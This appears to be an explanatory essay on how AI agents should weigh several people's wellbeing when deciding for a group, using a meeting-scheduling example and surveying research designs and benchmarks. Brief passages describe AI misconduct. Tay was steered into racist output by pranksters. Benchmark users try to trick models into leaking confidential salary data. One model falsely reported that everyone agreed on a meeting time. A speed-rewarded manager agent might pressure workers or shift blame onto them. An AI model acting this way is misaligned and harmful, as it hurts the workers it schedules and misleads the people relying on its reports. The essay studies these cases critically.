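so each member of team $k$ has a weight of $1/(K n_k)$. That is 1/4 for someone in the small team and 1/16 for someone in the large one. The agent is adding up wellbeing with unequal weights, and nobody chose those weights for a moral reason. Here the two methods disagree whenever the large team's gain per person is between 0.5 and 2. To get back to the ordinary average, the agent has to multiply each team's average by its headcount before combining them.

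The same weights can protect Ana by accident. If the company lists her as a one-person site and her nine colleagues as another site, moving the meeting in the large-cost version lowers the average of the site averages from 10 to 7.5, so the agent doesn't move it. But her wellbeing would also count nine times as much as a colleague's when she stood to gain. If a new slot raised her from 10 to 17 and lowered each of the nine from 10 to 4, the average of the site averages would rise to 10.5 while the total fell from 100 to 53.

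An agent that can move people between teams can raise the teams' average wellbeing without helping anyone. Suppose one team has wellbeing levels of 12, 12 and 9, and another has levels of 5 and 7. Their averages are 11 and 6. If the agent moves the person at 9 to the second team and that person's wellbeing stays the same, the averages rise to 12 and 7. Statisticians call this effect the Will Rogers phenomenon.

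### Who is on the list

Suppose that nine people on Ana's team have a wellbeing of 10 and hers is 4, so the average is 9.4. If the agent removes her from the team, the average rises to 10 because it now covers only the other nine, though nobody has gained anything. An agent that kept maximising this average would go on removing the person who was worst off until everyone left was equally well off, even if only one person remained.

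Adding up the members' levels doesn't solve the problem. Ana's departure lowers the total from 94 to 90 even if she leaves for a job that suits her much better. If the agent recruits someone whose level is 8 elsewhere and would be 5 on this team, the total rises by 5, although the recruit loses 3 and nobody else gains.

The agent avoids both errors if it lists everyone its decision affects and uses the same list for every option. The average for all ten people falls from 9.4 to 9.2 if Ana would be at 2 after leaving, and rises to 9.8 if she would be at 8 in a new job. With a fixed list, the average and the total always give the same ranking of the options. This is hard to do in practice because the company probably stops collecting data about Ana on the day she leaves.

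Philosophers disagree about whether to use averages or totals when they compare populations made up of different people. *What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland 2022) discusses two cases from the philosopher Ben Bradley. If a group's wellbeing is the sum of its members' wellbeing, a billion people with excellent lives are worse off as a group than a large enough number of people whose lives are barely good. If it is the average, one person can have too much influence. Bradley compares 100 moderately well-off people with a group of 99 unhappy people and George, who is extraordinarily well off. Suppose the first hundred are each at 10, the 99 are each at 4 and George is at 700. The second group then has the higher average, 10.96. Bradley still considers the average the most plausible of the measures he examines. An agent deciding whether Ana stays on the team doesn't need to settle this, because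 she exists either way.

The agent's total excludes customers and other teams for the same reason it excluded Ana after she left. Suppose the team could close its help desk early on Fridays. Each of the ten members would gain 1, and each of 60 customers would lose 0.2. The team's total would rise by 10, but the total for everyone affected would fall by 2.

If every team has an agent that counts only its own members, all the teams can end up worse off. Suppose passing an unfinished report to another team raises the first team's wellbeing by 2 points and lowers the second team's by 3. With two such teams, each agent helps its own team by passing its report on, whatever the other agent does. But if both do, each team ends up 1 point worse off than if neither had.

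Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study a version of this problem in which each person, called a principal, has a machine that acts for them alone. They prove that even when the machines share their principals' preferences exactly and respond to one another without mistakes, the outcome can still be far below the best available one. In the worst cases, the shortfall is almost the whole distance between the lowest and highest conceivable averages.

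### Does a team have a wellbeing of its own?

We say that a change was good for the department or bad for the company, so it might seem that the agent should count the team as well as its members. Wiland distinguishes four views of what such statements about groups could mean.

- On the *reductive* view, a group's wellbeing is some mathematical function of its members' wellbeing, such as the sum or the average.
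- On the *independent* view, it consists in something else entirely. A manufacturer might be better off the more widgets it makes.
- On the *partial* view, it depends both on the members' wellbeing and on something else, such as success in the group's mission.
- On the *eliminativist* view, groups exist but have no wellbeing, and talk about it is shorthand for talk about the members.

Wiland thinks different views may be right for different groups. He finds eliminativism plausible for people waiting outside a shop and the independent view plausible for a corporation. He considers groups made up of other groups especially complex and sets them aside, so his account doesn't directly cover a company made up of teams.

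In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) argues that organised groups have wellbeing, mainly on the grounds that most theories of wellbeing already imply it. A firm with a procedure for making decisions can have goals that no single employee has, and if goals are desires or close to them, then on a desire theory the firm does better when it reaches them. Objective list theories often include achievement, and firms can achieve things. *The Good Life & Group Agents* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, also argues that some groups are genuine subjects of wellbeing.

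Individualists reply that wellbeing requires someone for whom things go well or badly. Wiland quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds that "collectivities have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals". Baujard (2009) attributes much the same view to Bentham, classing him among those who derive the collective interest only from individual utilities. *Group Agents and Moral Status* (Lovett and Riedener, 2021) gives a more precise version of the argument: only something conscious can have wellbeing, and organisations aren't conscious, so they have none.

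Takahashi accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. His counterexample is Ian, who lives to 75 but spends two thirty-year periods in a vegetative state, without even the capacity for consciousness. We can say that Ian's life as a whole was unfortunate for him, yet it is unclear whether Ian, considered over all 75 years, has the capacity for consciousness. Takahashi proposes that something can have wellbeing only if it is capable of consciousness or has a part with wellbeing. Most organisations meet this condition because they contain people, but chairs do not.

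Ian's case seems to me to show less than Takahashi needs. Ian's life was unfortunate because of what one conscious person missed, and a company has no experiences of its own to miss. The new test is also only a necessary condition. The case for group wellbeing therefore depends mostly on the argument about goals, which will persuade only people who think that reaching a goal can be good for something that never feels anything.

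The agent has to decide whether to add an eleventh row to the table, for the team itself. In the earlier case, the late slot lowers Ana from 10 to 0.5 and raises each of her nine colleagues from 10 to 11, so the total falls by half a point. If the agent gives the team its own row with a gain of 1, the total rises by half a point instead, and the agent moves the meeting. If that gain is the pleasure of working together at a better hour, the agent has counted it twice, because the colleagues' scores already include it. If it is anything else, Ana loses her night's sleep for a benefit that no member of the team receives.

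In one of Takahashi's examples, a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and stockholder is better off, but the company is losing assets, so we might call the decision bad for the company. An agent that gave enough weight to the company's interest would reject the change even though it benefits all of these people. That conflicts with the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, unless the company counts as one more individual. Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status.

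The agent can have duties to the team without adding the team's wellbeing to the total as a separate item. Lovett and Riedener argue that we can owe it to organisations to be grateful and keep our promises, though organisations have no right to vote or to life. If the agent promised the team it would publish schedules a month ahead, that promise is a reason to do so, whether or not the team has wellbeing of its own.

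### Counting the same benefit twice

Wiland also suggests the reverse, that members can be better off simply because their group is. He imagines two runners who each finish sixth for their college teams, Arkansas and Brigham Young University (BYU), in identical times. Only the first five runners on each team count towards the result, and Arkansas wins. The BYU runner grew up in Arkansas and is just as pleased about the victory. Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner still benefits in a way the other doesn't, because she belongs to the winning team.

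If both kinds of dependence hold, a benefit to a member can raise the group's wellbeing, which in turn raises the member's again. In Wiland's illustration, you have a wellbeing of 50 and your department has 500. Half of the department's wellbeing depends equally on its five members, and a tenth of yours depends on the department. You make a discovery that raises your wellbeing by 20%, to 60. The department's then rises by 2%, to 510. That raises yours by another 0.2%, to about 60.1, which raises the department's to about 510.1. Each round of increases is a hundredth the size of the one before, so they soon become negligible.

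Wiland uses these figures to show that the idea isn't absurd, but they also show how a sum can double-count a benefit. If the agent adds your increase to the department's, it records a gain of about 20 from a discovery that was worth 10 to you. Any benefit that members get from the team's gain belongs in their own rows, and it may be very small. In the large-cost version of the meeting, the team's total rises by 3%. If a tenth of Ana's wellbeing depended on the team's, she would gain 0.3% of 4, or 0.012 points, against her loss of 6.

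Within a single team, double counting may do no harm. If the team's row is the sum of its members' rows, every total doubles and the ranking of options stays the same. Double counting does harm when the agent also counts people outside the team. In the help desk example, the members gain 10 from closing early and the customers lose 12. An extra row for the team raises the members' total to 20, so the agent closes the desk early. An employee who belongs to three teams would count four times, once as a person and once through each team.

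### When output stands in for the members

Companies measure what a team produces more often than how its members are doing. *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams* (Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues, 2016) surveys how computer scientists and organisational psychologists put teams together, and the usual goal is performance. The psychologists study satisfaction and motivation too, but as influences on performance. An agent built on that model would count Ana's satisfaction only as far as it affected her work.

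Suppose each of the ten people handles 10 customer cases a week. After the meeting moves to a time that is three in the morning for Ana, each colleague handles 11, and she still handles 10 by working through her exhaustion. Output rises from 100 to 109. Even a breakdown of output by person shows no decline, although Ana's wellbeing has fallen to 4. Benchmarks that score an agent by its team's output wouldn't measure this harm either.

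Some measures of teamwork start from a separate figure for each member and then combine them. Roman, Ari and Mell (2022), in *The Harmony Index*, propose one for teams of people, software agents or both. They tested it on 1.67 million data points from *Heroes of the Storm*, an online game between teams of five, where the "agents" are the game's 90 characters. For a pair A and B, let $p_{AB}$ be the share of games won when both are on the team, $p_A$ the share A wins without B, and $p_B$ the share B wins without A. The index is

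$$H = \sqrt{\frac{p_{AB}}{p_A}\cdot\frac{p_{AB}}{p_B}}.$$

A value above 1 means the pair does better together on balance. The index multiplies the members' relative gains, so it is closer to the Nash product than to a sum, although Roman and colleagues call it utilitarian.

The index can be above 1 even when one member does worse. If playing together raises one member's win rate by half and cuts the other's by 30%, the index is √(1.5 × 0.7), or about 1.02. In the data, character 7 wins 46.28% of its games and character 39 wins 58.61%. Together they win 57.13%. Their index is about 1.1 because the first character's large improvement outweighs the second's small decline. In about 40% of the 2,890 classified pairs, one member did better and the other did worse.

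An index below 1 doesn't show which partner is worse off either. Characters 53 and 37 score 0.90 together, but 53 wins 2.46% more often than usual, while 37 wins 19.61% less often, falling from 52.94% of games to 42.56%. A pair in which each member won 10% less often could get the same score. Roman and colleagues worry about a few extreme pairs in which one member benefits greatly while a previously successful partner starts to lose more often than it wins. They think a selfish person or program could exploit such pairings.

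An agent can find cases like this only if it keeps the two ratios as well as the index. But the ratios are win rates, which don't measure wellbeing. Character 37 isn't worse off for losing more games, because nothing can go well or badly for a character in a game. Even for a person, the win rate would leave out whether they enjoyed playing.

### Artificial members

Mixed teams of people and software also raise the question of whether to count the software's wellbeing. Any program whose choices satisfy the expected-utility axioms has a utility function, whether or not anything matters to it. Sourbut and colleagues point out that artificial systems may lack "utility" and "welfare" in the ordinary sense, or may have them in a form we can't observe. They treat an artificial agent's utility function as a record of the preferences it acts on, and warn that different agents' utilities may not be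 comparable.

The main example has two self-driving cars, each with one passenger. Each car can take the autobahn or a beachfront road, and sharing a road is worse because of congestion. The table adds up the cars' utilities and the passengers' utilities.

| | Cars | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| First takes the autobahn, second the beachfront | 6 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
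| First takes the beachfront, second the autobahn | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Both take the beachfront | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The first car's utility function favours the autobahn, but its passenger would rather see the beach. A supervising agent that added up the cars' utilities would be indifferent between the two ways of splitting up the cars, even though one is worth 10 to the passengers and the other 6.

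Adding the assistants' scores can give the wrong answer even when each assistant has exactly its principal's preferences. Suppose Ana's assistant scores a new slot at −6 and Ben's scores it at +10, but Ben's assistant uses units a tenth the size of Ana's. The assistants' scores add up to +4, while the total for Ana and Ben is −5 in Ana's units. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and fully capable agents reach an outcome that is Pareto optimal for their principals. But that outcome is guaranteed to have the highest average welfare only if the agents' scales also match their principals' up to a common factor.

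The supervising agent may learn something about what a program's principal wants from the program's utility function, but that function doesn't justify giving the program its own row in the table. If a scheduling bot on Ana's team had its own row, a developer could decide where the meeting went by multiplying the bot's rewards by a thousand. The bot would then dominate the total like Nozick's utility monster, but without needing an extraordinary capacity for happiness.

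Whether a program could have wellbeing in the ordinary sense depends on the account of wellbeing. For a hedonist, it depends on whether the program feels anything. A desire theorist who thinks having goals is enough may already want to include it. Takahashi's argument about goals seems to cover programs too, but his test excludes a program that isn't conscious and has no parts with wellbeing. A company could therefore qualify when the software it runs doesn't. If a program did have wellbeing, the agent would have to include it among those affected and would still have to find out how its gains compare with Ana's.

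Until then, a headcount should include only people. Suppose the eight-person team from the start of this section consists only of people, while the two-person team also has six programs and is recorded as a team of eight. An agent that multiplies each team's average gain by its recorded headcount will credit the small team with 16 points instead of 4, and will choose it over the larger team, whose eight people could have gained 8 points in total.

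## How have artificial agents been designed to decide for a group?

In 2004, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described a program that applied the utilitarian sum directly, and named it Jeremy, after Bentham. Later designers tried other rules, most of which had problems already seen in the meeting example. Since 2025, the agents have usually been language models, and the weight a person gets often depends on their rank.

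### Jeremy and the utilitarian robot

Jeremy's user lists the possible actions and the people each one would affect. For every person, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, how long it would last and how likely it is. CogSci Summaries, a website that summarises research papers, gives the rule as

$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum \text{intensity} \times \text{duration} \times \text{probability},$$

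with one term for each person. The right action is the one with the highest total.

Suppose moving the meeting has an 80% chance of giving Ana five bad hours at an intensity of −3, which comes to −12. Each of her nine colleagues has a 50% chance of two slightly better hours at an intensity of 1, which adds 1 per colleague. The total is −3, so the meeting stays. Jeremy can't check whether Ana would have five bad hours or three. With three, her term is −7.2, the total is 1.8, and the meeting moves.

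An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a machine would calculate utility more reliably and impartially than people do. That is true of the arithmetic, but the estimates still come from a person, who may be one of the nine. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) points out that consequentialism has many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. Jeremy's formula implicitly settles several of them by counting only pleasure, treating one hour at −6 as equal to six hours at −1, and giving no priority to the worst off.

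The Andersons moved away from the pure sum. They noted that many ethicists think it can permit violating someone's rights, for example by killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Their later approach weighs several duties against one another and uses intensity, duration and the number of people affected to judge how much each duty matters in a given case.

The philosopher Christopher Grau objected to utilitarian robots in "There Is No 'I' in 'Robot'" (2006), which discusses the film *I, Robot*. In one scene, a robot can rescue either a detective, who has a 45% chance of surviving, or a girl, who has an 11% chance. It rescues the detective, who never gets over it. Later, a central computer decides to sacrifice some people, and everyone's freedom, to protect humanity. Grau thinks that robots shouldn't treat people this way, because doing so ignores their rights and the separateness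 of persons. He finds the same reasoning less troubling when robots apply it to each other, since a robot with no self has no life of its own to lose.

The scene with the central computer supports the objection better than the rescue scene does. The detective and the girl each have one life at stake, so a rescuer who never adds up different people's claims could also save the one more likely to survive. Only the central computer imposes losses on some people because the gains to others add up to more.

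### Agents with a conscience

Jeremy advises a group from outside, whereas Barbara Grosz and her collaborators at Harvard studied agents that belong to a team and sometimes get a better offer than the work they have agreed to do. In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (Glass and Grosz, 2003), the team maintains a computer network. A member who has agreed to upgrade an operating system might get the chance to hear a Nobel Prize winner speak at the same time.

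The agent decides whether to keep a commitment by estimating its own present and future income if it keeps the commitment and if it breaks it. It also keeps a private score, in "brownie points", of how good a team member it has been. If the team's task is worth $b$ and the outside offer is worth $g$, keeping the commitment adds $g/b$ points and breaking it subtracts $b^2/g$ points. The agent rescales income and points so that the better option scores 1 on each, then averages the two using a weight the designer chooses.

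Suppose an agent has 100 brownie points and could drop a task worth 40 for an offer worth 80. If it keeps the task, it will have 102 brownie points and expects a total income of 900. If it drops the task, it will have 80 and expects 1,000. With half the weight on brownie points, keeping the task scores 0.95 and dropping it scores 0.89, so the agent keeps it. If brownie points have less than about 32% of the weight, it takes the offer.

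Glass and Grosz simulated twelve such agents for 52 weeks, with 400 team tasks and 250 to 350 outside offers a week. On average, the offers were worth more than the tasks. As the weight on brownie points rose, agents broke fewer commitments and earned more from the team's own tasks. But at the highest workload tested, their total income, including outside offers, peaked at a weight of about 0.3, because very conscientious agents turned down offers worth more than the damage that accepting them would have caused. At lower workloads, total income seemed to be highest with no brownie points, and it was nearly constant over a wide range of positive weights.

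Agents that knew when the collaboration would end also broke nearly three times as many commitments in the last week as agents with no known end date. Glass and Grosz recommend that designers not tell their agents exactly how long the collaboration will last, but withholding this is harder to justify if some team members are people.

The main weakness for present purposes is that the team shares the cost of a broken commitment equally, but the agent's income estimate includes only its own share. Suppose an agent leaves a task worth 40 for an offer worth 80, nobody can take over the task, and the team loses 60. The agent earns 80 and pays 5, so it is 35 better off than if it had stayed. Each of the other eleven agents loses 5, so the team's total falls by 20. Brownie points are meant to discourage such choices, but they depend only on the values of the task and the offer and on the agent's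 record, so the agent loses the same number of points whether an idle colleague covers for it or nobody can.

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, used the same simulator to study teams whose members differed in how responsible they were. The less responsible agents did only slightly better, at the others' expense. Glass and Grosz add that if all the agents are less responsible, each ends up worse off.

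The scheduler that hands out tasks is the part of these simulations most like a supervising agent. Under one policy, it gives the most valuable tasks to the agents with the best records. Each week, it halves an agent's old penalty, then adds 1 for every broken commitment that a colleague covered and 5 for every one that nobody could cover. Glass and Grosz let an agent forgive itself more easily for leaving to look after a sick relative than for going to a baseball game. The scheduler ignores the reason for an absence, so it would penalise both equally.

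### Choosing one option for several people

Group recommender systems use every member's ratings to pick one film, programme or restaurant for the whole group. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Judith Masthoff compared many rules for choosing television programmes for several viewers.

- **Average** picks the option with the highest mean rating.
- **Least misery** picks the option whose lowest rating is highest.
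- **Average without misery** removes every option that anyone rates below a threshold, then picks the highest mean from what is left.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Dana rate three places for lunch from 1 to 10, and the threshold is 4.

| | Ana | Ben | Dana | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse | 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Thai restaurant | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.33 | 5 |
| Salad bar | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

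The three rules pick different places. The average rule picks the steakhouse, although Ana can hardly eat anything there. Least misery picks the salad bar, which everyone finds acceptable but nobody likes much. Average without misery removes the steakhouse and picks the Thai restaurant.

Average is equivalent to the plain sum here, and least misery is maximin applied to ratings. Average without misery is often a sensible compromise in a group of three, but it causes trouble in larger groups because anyone can veto an option by rating it below a threshold. If each person independently rates one option in ten below the threshold, an option has a 35% chance of surviving in a group of ten and about a 0.5% chance in a group of fifty. The designer then has to lower the threshold or decide whose low ratings to ignore.

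The veto also rewards dishonesty. Ana likes the salad bar slightly more than the Thai restaurant, and if she lowers her rating for the Thai restaurant from 5 to 3, the system removes it and the group goes to the salad bar. Averaging is no safer, because if Ana gives the steakhouse 1 and the salad bar 10, their averages become 6.67 and 7.33, and the salad bar wins again.

### Learning a fair policy

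A group recommender applies its rule to options it already knows. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that this technique brings a crude act utilitarianism into any system that uses it, because its mathematics requires maximising. But the designer decides what the reward measures and how to combine different people's rewards, so a program could use reinforcement learning to make the worst-off worker as well off as possible, which isn't a utilitarian goal.

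Programs that learn to cooperate are commonly trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. In "Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" (2021), Zimmer, Glanois, Siddique and Weng instead trained agents to maximise a welfare function that also values equality, such as a rank-weighted sum. Each agent has a neural network with one part for efficiency and another for equity. Zimmer and colleagues report that this method did better than earlier ones on both efficiency and equity in several simulated settings.

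Such a program has to apply the welfare function to the right quantity, as with Ana's night slots. If it applies the function to each reward separately as it arrives, taking turns scores no higher than always favoring the same worker, so the program has to keep track of what each worker has already received. If it applies the function to expected totals, tossing a coin once and giving everything to the winner scores as well as taking turns.

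### Why people misreport what they want

The agents described so far know everyone's rewards. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from what the person does. The person therefore benefits from revealing those preferences accurately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several people, called principals. The robot watches each of them work, infers what they value, and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so they can benefit from misleading the robot.

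Suppose three colleagues each show a robot how to divide a ten-hour shift between tidying a laboratory and preparing samples, and the robot copies their average. Ana thinks two hours of tidying is best, Dana four and Ben six. If each demonstrates what they think best, the robot tidies for four hours. If Ben tidies for all ten hours instead, the average rises to 5.33, closer to the six he wants. But Ana can respond by not tidying at all, which lowers it to 4.67. Once everybody exaggerates, the demonstrations no longer show what anyone wants.

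Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for a widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration, so a designer can't rely on cheating being too complicated. A better rule for combining the demonstrations can't solve the problem in general either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a rule that never rewards dishonesty must let one person choose, restrict the group to two possible outcomes, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

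One real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. Other users didn't want that, but the pranksters sent a great many messages, and theirs were more extreme.

Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who perform them. If Ben tidies for ten hours when he thinks six is right, he wastes four hours of his own day. Suppose he loses 1 point for each hour that his own tidying or a robot shift differs from his ideal. Each extra hour he tidies to mislead the robot loses him 1 point, but it also moves every robot shift a third of an hour closer to his ideal, which gains him a third of a point per shift. He therefore loses by cheating if the robot works only one shift, but if it works a hundred, each extra hour gains him about 33 points for the 1 he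 loses.

Fickinger and colleagues call a situation *collegial* when people get enough of their reward from their own work. They prove that people who care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations always do best by being honest. A weaker concern also leaves less room for manipulation. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of preferences that allow it falls from one third to one ninth when voters also care directly about the option they vote for.

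Scheduling is a hard case for this remedy because an agent might watch a team for a month and then set its meetings for years. Pretending to hate late calls for that month could be well worth the trouble. Attendance records are probably still better evidence than a poll, because misleading the agent would mean skipping meetings one wanted to attend. But attendance, like any observed choice, doesn't always reflect what people prefer. If Ana keeps turning up at three in the morning because she is afraid for her job, the agent will conclude that the hour suits her.

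### A manager that answers to the stakeholder

These projects mostly examined one part of the problem in a simplified setting. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose an agent that would do a project manager's whole job. Their Manager Agent takes a broad goal, such as producing a quarterly report for a client, from a human "stakeholder" and breaks it into tasks. It then assigns the tasks to people and programs, monitors progress and changes the plan when something goes wrong. The stakeholder supervises but doesn't approve each decision.

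The agent's reward follows the stakeholder's preferences about things like cost, speed and quality, with penalties for breaking rules. Workers have their own reward functions in the model, but the agent's reward doesn't include them. If moving Ana's call to three in the morning makes the project finish a day earlier, the agent gains from the move, and her lost sleep affects its reward only if it slows the work down or breaks a rule. A company could protect her sleep with a rule against calls at night, but only if somebody thought of it in advance.

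Masters and colleagues tested three versions based on GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, on 20 simulated projects with simulated human workers. One version chose types of action at random, one reasoned step by step before each action, and one assigned every task at the start.

| | Goals achieved | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.313 | 0.589 |
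| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The version that never intervened after the start achieved the most, so Masters and colleagues suggest that managerial intervention can do harm. The version that reasoned at each step followed the rules best but was slow, averaging nearly 47 hours per project, largely because tasks had to wait for a human to finish something. An agent rewarded for speed might avoid these delays by giving people's work to a program or pressing them to be available at odd hours.

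Masters and colleagues warn that the agent could learn to give one group of workers all the interesting tasks, or could let a worker take the blame for a failure of the system. They propose adding formal fairness criteria to its objective, such as envy-freeness, which means that nobody would rather have someone else's share, and the maximin share, which means that each person gets at least as much as they could secure by dividing everything up and taking the worst portion. But their tests measured only whether the agent met its goals and followed the rules, its speed, and how well it served and informed the stakeholder. They didn't measure how any worker fared, so they provide no evidence that a fairer manager would work.

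### Language models with several users

A language model that assists a whole team may get conflicting requests from people with different rights and responsibilities. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a),$$

where $U_i$ covers how well the action serves user $i$'s task, preferences and privacy, and $w_i$ is that user's weight. The agent may choose only among actions that respect two kinds of rule. It can't satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority, and it can't reveal information to people who aren't allowed to see it.

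They tested 26 models on three kinds of task:

- In the first, users give conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks to continue and to post about it on a personal blog.
- In the second, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and some users try to trick their way in.
- In the third, the model arranges a meeting by asking people when they are free.

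These are the scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models.

| | Picks the right requests | Keeps secrets | Serves authorised users | Arranges a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, but about 40% of the time it failed to give authorised users what they asked for. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but less discreet. Its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a single test at the start would have missed this decline.

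Scheduling was the hardest task, and even the best model failed one time in five. An older model, Llama-3-70B, announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required participant had just said he couldn't make it. Yang and colleagues also ran the same cases with a single organiser who knew everyone's calendar and did all the talking, which raised the success rates of the four models tested by 15 to 32 percentage points. The models apparently have more trouble keeping track of several people than finding a free hour. Success rates also fell when a weaker program played the users, so the absolute figures may not carry over to real teams.

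Even a perfect score wouldn't settle Ana's case, because the main test is whether every required participant is available at the chosen time. Three in the morning is valid if Ana says she could attend and ruled out if she says she couldn't, regardless of how much she would lose or the others would gain. The agent never has to compare her loss of 6 with nine gains of 1.

### Who sets the weights

Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in their benchmark in advance. When instructions conflict, the model must follow the person with the most authority, rated from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. A list of names determines who may see confidential material, and in the meeting task everyone has equal weight. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model follows a given rule, but doesn't test whether it can find a good one. Yang and colleagues say they aren't recommending the fixed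 hierarchy, and that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power. In deployment, they want authority to come from explicit rules that people can inspect, and users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

A model may also judge authority by job title, even when the prompt assigns it differently. In one experiment, the prompt gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title, with the explanation that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models tested did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests it relied partly on the titles.

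In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) use ordinary code, rather than the model, to decide who may see what and whose instructions come first. A separate copy of the model then writes each user's reply, and more code checks the replies before anyone sees them. With this system, none of the four models they tested leaked anything on the confidentiality task. When instructions conflicted, the GPT model's accuracy on the instructions of the users with the most authority rose from 31% to 78%. The average score per user stayed below 18% for all four models. Fan and colleagues explain that the system often has to reject requests from users with less authority.

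Their rule gives each user a weight that rises with authority, and it treats the core goals of the highest-ranking users as requirements. If none of those requirements concerns the meeting time, the agent compares the weighted gains and losses. Suppose weights are proportional to authority and the nine colleagues are all at level 4. In the large-cost version, their gains count for 9 × 4 = 36. If Ana is at level 2, her loss counts for 6 × 2 = 12 and the meeting moves. If she is a director at level 10, her loss counts for 60 and the meeting stays. She would lose the same amount of sleep at either level, but the agent protects her sleep only if her level is above 6. If her manager outranks everyone and has made the late slot a core goal, the agent doesn't compare the gains and losses.

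## What do people want from an agent that decides for a group?

In most of these designs, a developer or employer chose the rule. Another approach is to find out how people think a decision-maker should treat a group. Psychologists have tested this with simple choices, and other researchers have measured how workers react when software manages them.

### One drink for two guests

In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine managing a hotel. Participants saw how much each of two guests would enjoy each of four drinks, and had to choose one drink to serve to both. In this example, each drink is the best choice under a different rule.

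| | Guests' enjoyment | Best-off guest | Sum | Worst-off guest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drink | 3 and 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Second drink | 5 and 8 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Third drink | 4 and 11 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Fourth drink | 12 and 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

A manager who wants one guest to be as happy as possible serves the fourth drink, while a utilitarian manager serves the third. A manager who follows maximin serves the second, and one who considers only equality serves the first.

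A single choice reveals little, since someone might like the second drink for its fairly high sum as well as for its worst-off guest. Each participant therefore made 20 choices, and Gates and colleagues fitted a model to them. For each rule, the model divides a drink's score by the best score on offer, so the second drink gets 1 on maximin and 13/15 = 0.87 on the sum. The model also gives each participant four weights that add up to 1, one for each rule. If $F(k)$ lists the four scores of drink $k$ and $\theta$ lists the weights, the chance of choosing that drink is

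$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot F(k)}}{\sum_j e^{\theta \cdot F(j)}}.$$

Someone who put all their weight on maximin would pick the second drink 33% of the time, compared with 26% for someone who put it all on the sum. Because these rates are close, it takes many choices to distinguish the two with the model.

Of the 36 people who did the basic version, 83% put the largest weight on maximin and 3% on the sum. Weights fitted to half the participants predicted 73% of the other half's choices on new tables, compared with 25% for guessing. When the manager was a robot, maximin still fitted best for 63% of 35 people. It fitted best for 83% of people when the robot's guests were friends and 71% when they were strangers. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 35 people in each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

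In another version, 33 participants learned that they were one of the guests but not which one, which is close to the position of Harsanyi's observer. The share whose choices best fitted maximin fell to 48%, although this difference wasn't significant either. Rawls expected people in such a position to consider only the worst outcome, but the choices of another 27% best fitted the rule that favours the best-off guest. Some participants treated the choice as a gamble, and one wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy". Their pay didn't depend on the drink, so they risked nothing by gambling.

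Two further experiments tested repeated choices. Suppose the manager serves two rounds from the table above. Applying maximin to each round means serving the second drink twice, which gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving the third drink once and the fourth once gives them 16 and 13, so the worse-off guest gets 13 instead of 10, despite having one bad round. Among 24 people who served two rounds, maximin was the best-fitting rule for 87% when Gates and colleagues applied it to the totals, but for only 58% and 46% when they applied it to the first and second rounds separately.

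With three rounds, the model predicted only 11% of choices on new tables (guessing would get 5%), perhaps because the totals were hard to work out. When 60 new participants saw the totals directly, maximin fitted 90% of those shown two-round totals and 83% of those shown three-round totals. This supports keeping a running total for Ana's team, since people seem to accept a bad week for someone if later weeks make up for it.

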